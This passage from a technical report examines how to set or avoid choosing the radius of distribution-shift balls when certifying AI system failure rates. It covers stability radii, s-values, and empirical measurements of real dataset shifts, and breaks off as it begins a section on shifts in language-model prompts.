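The radii in the last table came from a change in test orders that Subbaswamy and colleagues had already observed at a second hospital. An evaluator who has to report before deployment has no such measurement. Statisticians know how to set a radius for the error from testing on a finite sample. To set one for later shifts, an evaluator needs either data from the new distribution or an assumption about it. Namkoong and colleagues instead calculate how large a shift would have to be to make the system unacceptable.

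### Sampling error

Earlier sections put the ball around P and allowed for sampling error separately. Much of the optimization literature instead puts the ball around the test sample and makes it just large enough for the worst case to cover the truth about P. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, proved that the right radius for a smooth f-divergence is ρ/n, where n is the sample size and ρ is a quantile of a chi-square distribution. For a chi-square ball and a one-sided limit at 95% confidence, ρ is 2.71. For KL, the radius is half as large. In large samples, the worst case is then close to

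mean loss + √(ρ × variance of the loss / n)

With 100 failures in 10,000 prompts, the radius is 0.00027 and the bound is 1.16%, the same as the usual limit from a normal approximation. The result also holds for some dependent data, such as Markov chains whose state quickly becomes nearly independent of the starting point.

The worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the true rate in about 95% of samples, even though the ball may not contain P. The ball contains only re-weightings of the 10,000 tested prompts, so the bound is zero if none of those prompts fails. A ball that must contain P has to be larger. If the prompts fall into 100 kinds and the ball must include the true frequencies of all of them, ρ rises from 2.71 to 123 and the bound rises to 2.1%.

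A Wasserstein ball around a sample can contain a continuous P, but the radius this requires shrinks very slowly if the inputs have many dimensions. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, derived the standard rates, which *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates. If P has enough finite moments, the expected order-1 distance between P and a sample of size n is at most a constant times

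- n^(−1/2) in one dimension
- n^(−1/2) ln(1 + n) in two dimensions
- n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d of 3 or more.

Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many inputs in one dimension and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if d were only 26, the number of independent directions that Liu and colleagues mention, halving the radius would take 67 million times as many images. Duchi and colleagues avoid this growth because they only need to cover the mean of one loss.

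Some recent methods choose the radius by simulation instead of theory. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) draws repeated samples from a set of candidate distributions and computes how large the ball around each sample must be to contain the distribution it came from. It then sets the radius using the least favorable candidate.

All of these radii go to zero as the number of test prompts grows, but next month's shift doesn't depend on how many prompts the developer tested this month. The increase in dosage prompts from 1% to 10% has a chi-square divergence of 0.82, about 3,000 times the radius that covers sampling error in a test of 10,000 prompts.

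### Pairing old inputs with new ones

In the insurance example, Blanchet and Murthy set the radius to the average transport cost of one explicit coupling, which is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. The same method works for any change an operator can try in advance. A hospital about to replace a scanner could scan 1,000 patients on both machines. If the patients are a random sample of those it will treat, the average difference between each patient's two images estimates an upper bound on the distance between the old and new distributions of images.

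This estimate is an ordinary average, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of pixels. If the differences lie on a scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039 for 1,000 pairs at 95% confidence. If the hospital paired each old image with a new image of a different patient, the average would still be a valid bound, but it would mostly measure differences between patients. For a single measurement with a normal distribution, random pairing gives an average gap of 1.13 standard deviations even when the distribution hasn't changed.

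This pairing isn't possible for a chatbot's new users, because nobody knows what they will write. Likewise, the hospital's radius covers the new scanner but not a new mix of patients.

### Unlabeled inputs from deployment

After deployment, the operator can collect inputs from Q and estimate the distance without checking any of the system's answers. The obvious estimate of a Wasserstein distance is the distance between the old sample and the new one. In high dimensions this estimate is far too large, because the slow rates above apply to both samples.

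Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distribution has not shifted. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, a point in one sample is on average at least 0.34 away from the nearest point in the other. Every transport plan moves points at least that far on average, so the estimated distance is at least 0.34, even though the true distance is zero. With a million inputs in each sample, it is still at least 0.21. The estimate is on average at least as large as the true distance, so it errs on the safe side, but a radius this large would make most certificates useless.

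Estimates of a divergence can be too low, which is unsafe because the chosen radius may then be too small. Two samples of continuous inputs have no points in common, so the analyst can't compare frequencies and has to fit a model of the density ratio. An imperfect model tends to make P and Q look too similar, as with the fitted Hellinger distance described earlier.

Operators often sort inputs into a few categories and compare the frequencies. This is easy to do accurately, but merging inputs can only lower a divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the true shift. For KL, the total is the divergence between the category frequencies plus the average divergence within the categories, weighted by Q. If the share of dosage prompts rises from 1% to 10%, the divergence between the category frequencies is 0.144 nats. If the distribution within dosage prompts also shifts by 1 nat, perhaps because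 users ask about more unusual drugs, the total is 0.244 nats, but the category counts still give 0.144.

Unlabeled inputs also can't reveal a conditional shift, such as when a revised dosage guideline makes old answers wrong. Once the operator has the new inputs, a direct test may be simpler than a certificate. If reviewers check 300 random prompts from the new traffic and find no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the new failure rate is at most 1%, without choosing a radius.

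### Past shifts and expert judgment

An operator with several years of records can measure how much the inputs changed from one month to the next and use the largest past change as the radius. If the next change is equally likely to have any rank in size among the past ones, the chance that it exceeds all k earlier changes is 1/(k + 1). A year of monthly data contains 11 changes, so the radius fails with probability 1/12, or about 8%. Reaching 95% confidence requires 19 past changes, and 99.9% requires 999, or more than 83 years of monthly data. Comparing days instead of months gives more changes, but daily changes are weak evidence of how far the inputs drift over a month.

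*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the radius depend on current conditions. A model forecasts the next observation, and the radius approximates a high quantile of the forecast error, scaled by the expected spread. Training uses a "pinball" loss, which for the 95% quantile penalizes a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. The method then adjusts the radius to improve decisions, so the radius may no longer approximate that quantile. The forecast errors measure how far single observations fall from a forecast, not the distance between two distributions.

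The assumption that future shifts will resemble past ones is weakest for the shifts that worry a chatbot's developer most. For example, when someone publishes a trick for getting around refusals, the monthly records may contain nothing like the shift that follows.

An analyst who has no records can ask experts. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) assumes that the shift in each numerical feature follows a Laplace distribution centered on zero, sets the width of that distribution from basic knowledge of the field, and derives the radius from the likelihood of such shifts. In its experiments, the trained models still did well when the estimates were imprecise. A certificate depends more heavily on the experts being right, because it guarantees nothing for distributions outside the ball, where a trained model can still do well.

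### Convention and tuning

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) observes that many robust training methods rely on "heuristic or even arbitrary choices" of the radius. It proposes a more systematic procedure that creates artificial shifts from the training data. It arranges the examples in each group along a line so that similar ones are close together, then holds out the first or last fifth as a validation set. The engineer keeps the radius that gives the highest accuracy on minority groups in these sets.

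Choosing the radius this way is sensible when training a model, but it doesn't show an evaluator how large future shifts will be. The certified failure rate of a finished system only rises as the radius grows, so an evaluator who picked the radius with the lowest rate would always choose zero.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) comes closer to what an evaluator needs. Its method chooses the radius by how often the bound covers the average loss on fixed batches of data. If no radius on the initial list reaches the target coverage, the method doubles the largest one until it reaches the target or the ball contains every possible distribution. The paper notes that covering a batch's average loss is different from covering the population mean. The coverage carries over to deployment only if the deployment data resemble the batches.

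### The smallest shift that breaks the system

Since none of these methods gives a defensible radius for an unknown future shift, Namkoong and colleagues ask the analyst for a tolerable average loss y instead. The stability of the system is

I(y) = min { KL(Q‖P) : mean loss under Q ≥ y }

for any y above the mean loss under P. If Q is closer to P than this, the mean loss stays below y. To calculate I(y), take any number λ and form a new distribution that multiplies the probability of each input by e^(λ × loss) and then rescales the total to 1. The KL divergence of Q from this "tilted" distribution is

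KL(Q‖P) − λ × (mean loss under Q) + ln E_P[e^(λ × loss)]

A KL divergence can't be negative. For λ ≥ 0 and a Q whose mean loss is at least y, rearranging therefore gives KL(Q‖P) ≥ λy − ln E_P[e^(λ × loss)]. The best λ gives equality, which is a classical result of Donsker and Varadhan:

I(y) = max over λ of: λy − ln E_P[e^(λ × loss)]

At this λ, the tilted distribution has a mean loss of exactly y and is the smallest shift that makes the system fail. To estimate I(y), the analyst replaces the expectation with an average over the test sample and searches for the best λ.

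For a failure rate, the expectation is 1 − p + pe^λ, and the maximum is the two-outcome KL formula:

I(y) = y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p))

If the chatbot fails on 0.01% of prompts and the operator tolerates 1%, the two terms are 0.046 and −0.010, so the stability radius is 0.036 nats. The dosage shift is four times as large, at 0.144 nats, but it can raise the failure rate to at most 0.1%, a tenth of what the operator tolerates. To make the stability radius as large as the dosage shift, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

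The result depends heavily on the choice of KL as the divergence. The next table lists the radius at which the worst-case failure rate reaches 1% under each of the five two-outcome formulas.

| Distance | Stability radius | Size of the dosage shift | Does the radius cover the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.09 | No |
| Hellinger | 0.064 | 0.156 | No |
| KL | 0.036 nats | 0.144 nats | No |
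| Chi-square | 0.98 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Density ratio | 100 | 10 | Yes |

### Estimation at high thresholds

Estimating stability becomes much harder as the threshold moves away from the average loss. Namkoong and colleagues study losses whose tail falls roughly like e^(−σt), as in a gamma distribution with shape α between ½ and 1 and mean α/σ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks like

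n^(−1/2) if y is below 2α/σ, and n^(−α/(σy)) if it is above

The rate therefore changes when the threshold passes twice the mean of the gamma distribution. At that point, halving the error takes four times as much data. At ten times the mean, it takes about 1,000 times as much. This happens because a higher threshold requires a larger λ, and once λ exceeds half of σ, e^(λ × loss) has infinite variance, so a few extreme losses dominate the sample average. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator avoids this slower rate. They construct pairs of distributions that are very hard to distinguish with a sample of size n, but whose stability differs by about the stated error. These rates assume that σ is the same for all the distributions considered. If σ can vary even slightly, the error may shrink only like 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the sample size.

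A failure rate doesn't have this problem, because the loss is never more than 1. The difficulty is instead the small number of failures. In a test of a million prompts with p = 0.01%, the standard error of the stability radius is about 0.001 nats. With no failures, the estimator returns an infinite stability radius, since no re-weighting of successes can produce a failure. The analyst should then use the upper binomial confidence limit for p in the formula. For 10,000 prompts without a failure, p is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, so the chatbot can withstand a shift of at least 0.025 nats at a tolerance of 1%.

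The stability radius I(y) also determines roughly how likely a sample is to reach an average loss of y by chance. For m independent inputs from P, that probability falls roughly like e^(−m I(y)). With 1,000 prompts and a stability radius of 0.036 nats, the chance of ten or more failures is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A shift of 0.036 nats is therefore small by the standards of this report's examples, but far larger than chance would produce in a sample of that size.

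### Queues and health surveys

Namkoong and colleagues first compared three rules for scheduling jobs on a single server. The jobs came in three types, and the cost of a job grew with the square of its time in the system. The first rule, the generalized c-μ rule, served the job with the highest product of service rate and current cost of further delay. The second was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, and the third served jobs in order of arrival. The researchers simulated each rule 100,000 times and set the threshold at about twice the neural network's average cost.

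| Rule | Average cost | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized c-μ | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Order of arrival | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The neural network had the lowest average cost, but the c-μ rule was slightly more stable, and this advantage grew at higher thresholds. Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five shifts, including a sudden rise in arrivals, a gradual slowdown of the server, and arrivals that rose and fell in cycles. The c-μ rule performed much better than the neural network under these shifts, even though it kept using the original service rates.

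The second experiment used a US health survey to predict whether people with low incomes had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. The models used 396 variables from 2015. The analysis let the distribution of ten core variables, including employment and overnight hospital visits, shift and kept the distribution of everything else fixed given these ten. As in the worst-subpopulation method, a second model had to estimate the error rate for each combination of these variables. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the lowest average error.

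| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.709 |

On data from later years, up to 2018, LightGBM became substantially less accurate while the other two stayed about the same. Namkoong and colleagues traced the drop to LightGBM relying too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed greatly over time.

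LightGBM had the lowest stability score and was the weakest model, but the gaps between the scores were misleading. LightGBM scored only 0.07 nats below the random forest, which did well in later years. The random forest scored 0.26 nats below logistic regression, yet the two performed similarly in those years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that even a measure limited to ten variables may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

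### Who judges the size of the shift

Namkoong and colleagues call choosing a plausible size of shift in advance "a longstanding open problem" and present stability as a way to avoid it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also calls stability measures more intuitive than worst-case risks because engineers don't have to specify the size of a set.

That is true for ranking systems, as long as the ranking is the same at every threshold of interest. But for failure rates under arbitrary shifts, ranking by stability adds no information, because the system with the lowest p always comes first, as it does when ranking by worst-case failure rate. The stability ranking can differ from the ranking by average when losses are graded, as in the queue, or when the analyst names the variables that may shift, as in the health survey.

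Deciding whether to deploy still requires choosing a radius. An operator who learns that the chatbot can withstand a shift of 0.036 nats has to judge whether the real shift will be smaller, which the evaluator couldn't do before. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer. That argument convinced researchers because an unrecorded cause, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain the data. But it relied on doctors being able to judge what was realistic for a hormone, and few people have any sense of how large a shift in nats is realistic.

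The worst-case distribution is easier to judge than the radius itself. For the chatbot, this distribution makes every failing prompt 100 times as common, and an operator might have an opinion on whether that could happen. But the factor of 100 is the tolerated failure rate divided by the measured one, so the operator can calculate it without any theory of divergences.

In training, the engineer can similarly reverse the problem by setting a target loss instead of a radius, which is called robust satisficing. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares this with training for a fixed radius. Robust satisficing works better if the engineer would have set the radius far too low. Training for a fixed radius works better once the radius exceeds the true shift, but it becomes too cautious if the radius is much too large. The choice therefore also depends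 on how well the engineer can guess the shift.

Allowing more kinds of shift adds another choice. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure stability against shifts that both re-weight inputs and alter them. For a failure rate, their KL version is

max over h ≥ 0 of: hy − θ₂ ln E_P[ exp( (h − θ₁ c(X, A))⁺ / θ₂ ) ]

where c(X, A) is the squared distance to failure and θ₁ and θ₂ are the prices of altering and re-weighting. With an infinite θ₁, nobody can alter inputs, and at θ₂ = 1 the formula gives the KL stability radius. Suppose instead that 5% of the chatbot's prompts can be turned into failures at a price of 0.1 each. The cheapest way to reach a failure rate of 1% is then to alter about 1% of the prompts, which costs 0.001, compared with 0.036 for re-weighting alone. The analyst no longer sets a radius but has to decide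 how many nats one unit of alteration is worth.

### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, developed a similar measure for statistical findings. It is based on the smallest shift, measured by KL divergence, that brings an estimate, such as a treatment effect, to zero, so that its sign could change. If D is the KL divergence of that shift, the s-value is e^(−D). A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough, and a value of 0 means no re-weighting of the data can bring the estimate to zero. For the mean μ of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the s-value is e^(−μ²/(2σ²)).

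Unlike a p-value, the s-value doesn't shrink towards zero just because the sample grows. Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same regression slope (0.5) and p-value (0.002) but s-values of 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. If only the distribution of the explanatory variable can shift, the first s-value also falls to 0, but the second stays at 0.63 because the true relation in that dataset is curved.

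Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend that readers who want a cutoff treat s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which is equivalent to a KL radius of 0.51 nats. They base this figure on their own experience and say that cutoffs should generally depend on the expected shift, so readers still have to choose a radius. The cutoff is far too strict for rare failures. The chatbot's s-value is 0.96, and at a tolerance of 1%, its failure rate would have to be about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ for the s-value to fall to 0.6. All three health models would pass, including LightGBM, although the threshold in that example was triple LightGBM's error.

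Gupta and Rothenhäusler also use the measure to decide which data to collect. An analyst computes a separate s-value for shifts in each variable, then measures, in the new population, the averages of the variables to which the estimate is most sensitive and re-weights the old data to match them. They tried this on data from a 1970s US employment program that raised participants' yearly earnings by an average of $820. A shift in age, education or previous earnings could reverse the sign of this effect, and the estimates did differ in sign between two groups within the sample, at +$1,637 in the first and −$848 in the second. When they used data mostly from the second group to predict the effect in the first, matching the averages of these three variables gave a smaller error than using the old data unchanged.

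## How large shifts between real datasets are

A stability radius of 0.036 nats is reassuring only if real datasets usually differ by less than that. Most studies of real shifts report how much accuracy a model lost, not how far the distribution moved. An evaluator with inputs from both distributions can get a lower bound on the distance by training a classifier to predict which distribution an input came from. That bound can be so high that a total variation or Hellinger certificate cannot rule out failure on most inputs, even when the model loses only a few points of accuracy.

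### Telling old inputs from new ones

Mix equal numbers of old and new inputs, and train a classifier to say which are new. Let B be the set of inputs that it labels as new. It is right about a new input with probability Q(B) and about an old one with probability 1 − P(B), so its accuracy is

a = ½ Q(B) + ½ (1 − P(B)) = ½ + ½ (Q(B) − P(B))

Total variation is the largest such difference, so

TV ≥ 2a − 1

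With the best possible classifier, the limit equals the true distance, a standard result that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) reviews. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that for any other classifier, the limit falls short of the true distance by twice the classifier's excess error. If the best classifier would be 90% accurate and the evaluator's is 85% accurate, the test gives 0.7 instead of 0.8.

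The evaluator has to measure accuracy on inputs the classifier did not see in training and allow for sampling error. With 2,000 such inputs, an observed accuracy of 90% supports a lower bound of about 0.78 on the total variation distance, at 95% confidence. Michel and Näf (2020) develop such bounds in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* and apply them to climate data. They prefer a bound to a yes-or-no test of whether two distributions are equal, because real distributions are seldom exactly equal.

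The classifier test can show that a radius is too small but never that it is large enough, because it gives no upper limit on the total variation distance between the datasets. Total variation ranges over all events, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains that there are too many of them to estimate it efficiently from a finite sample.

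The inequality TV² ≤ 1 − (1 − H²)² converts the result to Hellinger distance. The right side is also the Hellinger bound for a system that never fails under P, so any Hellinger certificate that covers the shift must be at least (2a − 1)². At a = 90%, total variation is at least 0.8 and Hellinger distance is at least 0.63. The total variation bound on the failure rate is then at least 80% and the Hellinger bound at least 64%, however safe the system was in testing.

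The classifier's accuracy also sets lower limits on the other distances, because sorting the inputs into "labeled new" and "labeled old" can't increase a divergence. The table assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on old and new inputs and that the system fails on 0.01% of its test inputs. Each entry is the lowest bound compatible with the classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier accuracy | Total variation | Hellinger | KL | Chi-square | Density ratio |
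|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.42% | 0.015% |
| 75% | 50% | 26% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 80% | 65% | 25% | 2.7% | 0.09% |

The last column looks favorable mainly because the classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of the largest density ratio. If one kind of input goes from one in a million inputs to one in 10,000, its density ratio is 100, but the accuracy hardly changes.

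*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a score of 0.93 for a classifier that separates two regimes in real market data. If the score is accuracy on balanced data, the total variation between the regimes is at least 0.86. If it is an AUC, the total variation is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)), or 0.63. Either way, when a system moves from one regime to the other, the total variation bound on its failure rate is at least 63%. The regimes come from a hidden Markov model, which groups periods by what their data look like, so they should be easy to separate. Two successive calendar years might differ much less.

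### Accuracy lost in fifteen tasks

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from hospital records, surveys, schools and lenders. (Two earlier benchmarks of real shifts, WILDS and Shifts, consist mostly of non-tabular data.) In each task, a model learns from some groups of people or institutions and makes predictions for others. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned model based on decision trees lost on six of the tasks.

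| What the model predicts | What separates old from new data | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Hypertension in people aged 50 or over | Body mass index (BMI) | 4.4 |
| Voting in a US presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
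| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The median accuracy loss across the 15 tasks is 5.1 points. Typical losses may be smaller, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in which well-tuned models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy.

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, including a mistake by the model, so it is at least as large as the loss of accuracy. This gives lower limits between 0.013 and 0.345, but the true distances can be far larger. In the hypertension task, the old and new data come from different BMI categories, so a classifier that sees BMI can always tell them apart. Total variation and Hellinger distance are then 1, and KL divergence is infinite. The smallest total variation or Hellinger ball that contains this shift gives a failure-rate bound of 100%, while the model lost 4.4 points of accuracy.

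A simple regression did much better than any such bound. Across the 15 tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy on the old data and the change in how common each label is together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the new data. However, an operator can't use this regression as a certificate, because Gardner and colleagues fitted it to the same tasks and the operator would have to know the new label frequencies in advance.

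### From California to Puerto Rico

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets. In one case, a model uses census variables to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold. Its failure rate rises from 18.3% in California to 28.6% in Puerto Rico.

The two-outcome formulas give the smallest shift that could cause this rise:

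| Distance | Smallest shift that explains the rise |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.103 |
| Hellinger | 0.086 |
| KL | 0.031 nats |
| Chi-square | 0.071 |
| Density ratio | 1.56 |

A ball with one of these radii would give a bound of exactly 28.6%, but the real distance is probably much larger. If a classifier can tell Californians from Puerto Ricans by their census answers with more than 55.2% accuracy, total variation exceeds 0.103, and the total variation bound exceeds the actual failure rate. At 60% accuracy, that bound would be at least 38%. At 90%, it would be at least 98%, the Hellinger bound would be at least 96%, and the bounds for the other three distances would be 100%.

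Adding a variable for how well a person speaks English reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. An extra variable can't bring two input distributions closer together, and this one should push them further apart, since far fewer people in Puerto Rico speak English well. The evaluator would therefore measure a larger shift and report a higher worst-case increase in failure rate, even though the model loses less accuracy.

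The variable helps because most of the original loss came from a conditional shift, a change in how income relates to the recorded variables. People with the same age, schooling and occupation have different chances of earning more than the threshold in the two places. Wang and colleagues attribute 89% of the loss, or about 9.2 points, to this shift, and only about 1.1 points to differences in who lives in each place.

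A radius measured on the inputs alone doesn't cover those 9.2 points. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) describes an older bound that includes them. When each input has one correct label before the shift and one after it, that bound takes the form

failure rate under Q ≤ p + TV between the inputs + share of inputs whose correct label changed

The third term, the conditional shift, can't be estimated from unlabeled inputs. Suppose the input distributions in California and Puerto Rico differed by 0.05 in total variation. An evaluator who assumed no conditional shift would report a bound of 23.3%, below the actual rate of 28.6%. If the distance were 0.2, the bound would be 38.3% and would hold, but only because the slack in the allowance for input shift happens to be larger than the conditional shift the evaluator overlooked.

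### How much of the change is conditional

The California example is typical of its testbed, in which Wang and colleagues found that conditional shifts were the most common kind. The first version of their study attributes most of the lost accuracy to conditional shift in a large majority of the pairs it counts, but gives the share as both 80% and 87.2%. The published version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* by Liu, Wang and colleagues, criticizes existing benchmarks for implicitly focusing on covariate shifts.

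Gardner and colleagues seem to disagree. In their tasks, the loss of accuracy had no clear relation to a measure of conditional shift, but it had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in label frequencies. However, a change in label frequencies usually changes the relation of outcome to input as well. Suppose a symptom is ten times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. If the share of patients who are sick rises from 2% to 10%, the share of those with the symptom who are sick rises from 17% to 53%, even though the symptom is as common as before within each group. This change would count as a label shift in one study and as a conditional shift in the other.

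Both studies also tested models trained against the worst distribution in a ball. If real shifts resembled that worst case, such training should help. Wang and colleagues found that robust training did no better than ordinary training, and that model type and tuning mattered more than the ball's shape or radius. Gardner and colleagues found that robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new data mainly by lowering accuracy on the old data.

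Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, studied experiments that many laboratories had repeated with the same procedure. The Pipeline project tested ten hypotheses about moral judgment in up to 17 populations each, and Many Labs 1 tested 15 effects from the social sciences at 36 sites, for a total of 680 studies. For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues predicted the result at one site using the full data from the other, but only background variables such as age, gender and political ideology from the site itself. They checked how often a 95% prediction interval contained the actual result.

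Intervals that ignored the shift missed too many results. Re-weighting the first site's participants to match those at the second didn't fix this and sometimes made coverage worse, because the intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from welfare-to-work experiments, where Lu and colleagues found that differences between participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

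But Jin and colleagues also report that conditional shifts were usually smaller than covariate shifts. To measure the conditional shift, they take the part of the change in the average outcome that re-weighting can't explain and divide it by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the background variables don't predict. For the covariate shift, they divide the change in each background variable's mean by that variable's standard deviation, then take the root mean square over all variables.

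A shift that is small in standardized units can still cause most of the change in an outcome. Suppose background variables explain 4% of the variance of an outcome with standard deviation 1. The part they predict then has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rest has a standard deviation of 0.98. If the predictable part shifts by 0.3 of its standard deviation and the rest by 0.2 of its own, they contribute 0.06 and 0.196 to the total change. The shift in the rest, which is the conditional shift, therefore accounts for 77% of the change. This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who measured shares of the lost accuracy.

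### Shifts that nobody aims at the failures

Jin and colleagues also used the replication data to test a worst-case bound. They built a KL ball around the re-weighted distribution and set its radius from the differences they had observed between sites, which an evaluator would not normally know. The resulting intervals contained the true result often enough but were very wide. Assuming only that the standardized conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift gave much shorter intervals, which reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses.

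Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of random shifts. Cut the space of inputs into M pieces that are equally likely under P. Multiply the probability of each piece by an independent random factor, and rescale the total to 1. Let v be the standard deviation of the factors divided by their mean. The density ratio then varies from piece to piece with a variance of about v², which is the chi-square divergence. For a failure set made up of whole pieces,

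largest increase in the failure rate within the chi-square ball: v √(p(1 − p))

typical change under random factors: v √(p(1 − p)/M)

The adversary makes every failing piece more common, whereas random factors make some more common and others rarer, so most of their effects cancel. The largest increase in the failure rate is √M times the typical change. For example, if M = 10,000, v = 0.5 and p = 1%, the largest increase is 100 times the typical change. The bound is then 6.0%, but the failure rate after a random shift will usually be between 0.9% and 1.1%.

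The shorter intervals have a close connection to the chi-square bound. For a failure that the background variables don't predict, the upper end of such an interval is about

p + t √(p(1 − p))

where t is the measure of covariate shift. This is the chi-square bound with radius t². However, t describes the typical change in the mean of one variable, while the square root of the chi-square divergence is the largest standardized change in the mean of any function of the inputs. If t is 0.05 and p is 1%, the upper end is 1.5%. For p = 0.01%, it is 0.06%, six times the tested rate, so even this more optimistic formula gives rare failures a large relative margin.

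The result is a forecast that holds if the shift is random, not a guarantee. Jin and colleagues limit their findings to studies that researchers repeat as faithfully as they can. They warn that the pattern may not hold if one site recruits university students and another only middle-aged people. It would also fail if someone looked for failing inputs and deliberately submitted more of them. Many operational changes fall between random shifts and deliberate attacks. For example, a new supplier or a new group of customers can move thousands of inputs in the same direction, so that the effects no longer cancel.

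### Measuring the distance on a summary

A total variation distance near 1 may reflect irrelevant details that the classifier used. For example, if every record carries a date, a classifier can perfectly separate last year's records from this year's, even if nothing else has changed. The evaluator can remove the date, or replace each input with a short summary, and measure the distance again. Neither change can increase an f-divergence such as total variation.

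The smaller distance, measured on the summary T, is valid if the failure rate at each value of T is the same before and after the shift. The pair of T and the outcome ("fail" or "not fail") then has the same density ratio as T alone, and therefore the same divergence. Merging all pairs with the same outcome can't increase that divergence, so the two-outcome formulas hold with the radius measured on T.

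This condition can hold by design. Suppose a clinic randomly assigns patients to two scanners and plans to increase the newer scanner's share from 10% to 40%, with no other changes. The summary can then be the scanner alone, because random assignment gives each scanner the same mix of patients as before. The total variation is 0.3, regardless of the number of pixels in the images.

The bound is less certain for the two hospitals in the sepsis study, whose doctors ordered a test for 11% and 23% of patients. Suppose the model fails on 6% of tested patients and 1% of the others at the first hospital, or 1.55% overall. With test orders as the summary, the density ratio is 2.09 and the bound is 3.2%. If both failure rates stay the same at the second hospital, its overall rate is 2.15%, which is within the bound. But if its tested patients are harder to diagnose and the model fails on 12% of them,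 the overall rate is 3.5%, which exceeds the bound.

A coarser summary reduces the distance but requires a stronger assumption. If the summary is the same for every input, the distance is zero and the bound is p, but the evaluator must assume that the overall failure rate doesn't change, which is what they set out to show. If the summary is the whole input, the evaluator only has to assume that there is no conditional shift. Even that assumption failed for the income model between California and Puerto Rico.

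A summary of the input that keeps only what the model uses, such as the values in the last layer of a neural network, determines the model's output. But whether that output is a failure also depends on the correct answer. For example, the original income model did not use English ability. It made the same predictions for people with identical records in both places, but those predictions were wrong more often in Puerto Rico. An evaluator who uses such a summary therefore has to argue that the correct answer depends on it in the same way before and after the shift.

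Checking the condition usually requires outcomes from the new distribution. Qiu and colleagues propose a test for assumptions of this kind, which needs fully labeled examples from the new population and checks whether an estimate that borrows old data agrees with the failure rate there. The old data make the estimate more precise if the assumption holds, but if it fails and the old and new inputs overlap only partly, the estimate can move arbitrarily far from the true rate as the sample grows.

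## Prompts sent to language models

An evaluator who wants to bound a shift in prompts has to decide what counts as a small change before choosing a radius. Prompts lack the columns that let an evaluator compare census answers or vital signs one at a time, and replacing one word in a prompt can matter more than rewriting the whole sentence.

### A year of real prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how prompts differ over time, between user groups and between places. They used the opening prompts of 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI models. WildChat's users got free access between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for sharing what they wrote. Seegmiller and Preum used a version without toxic conversations, so the data lack many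 of the prompts most likely to draw a dangerous reply.

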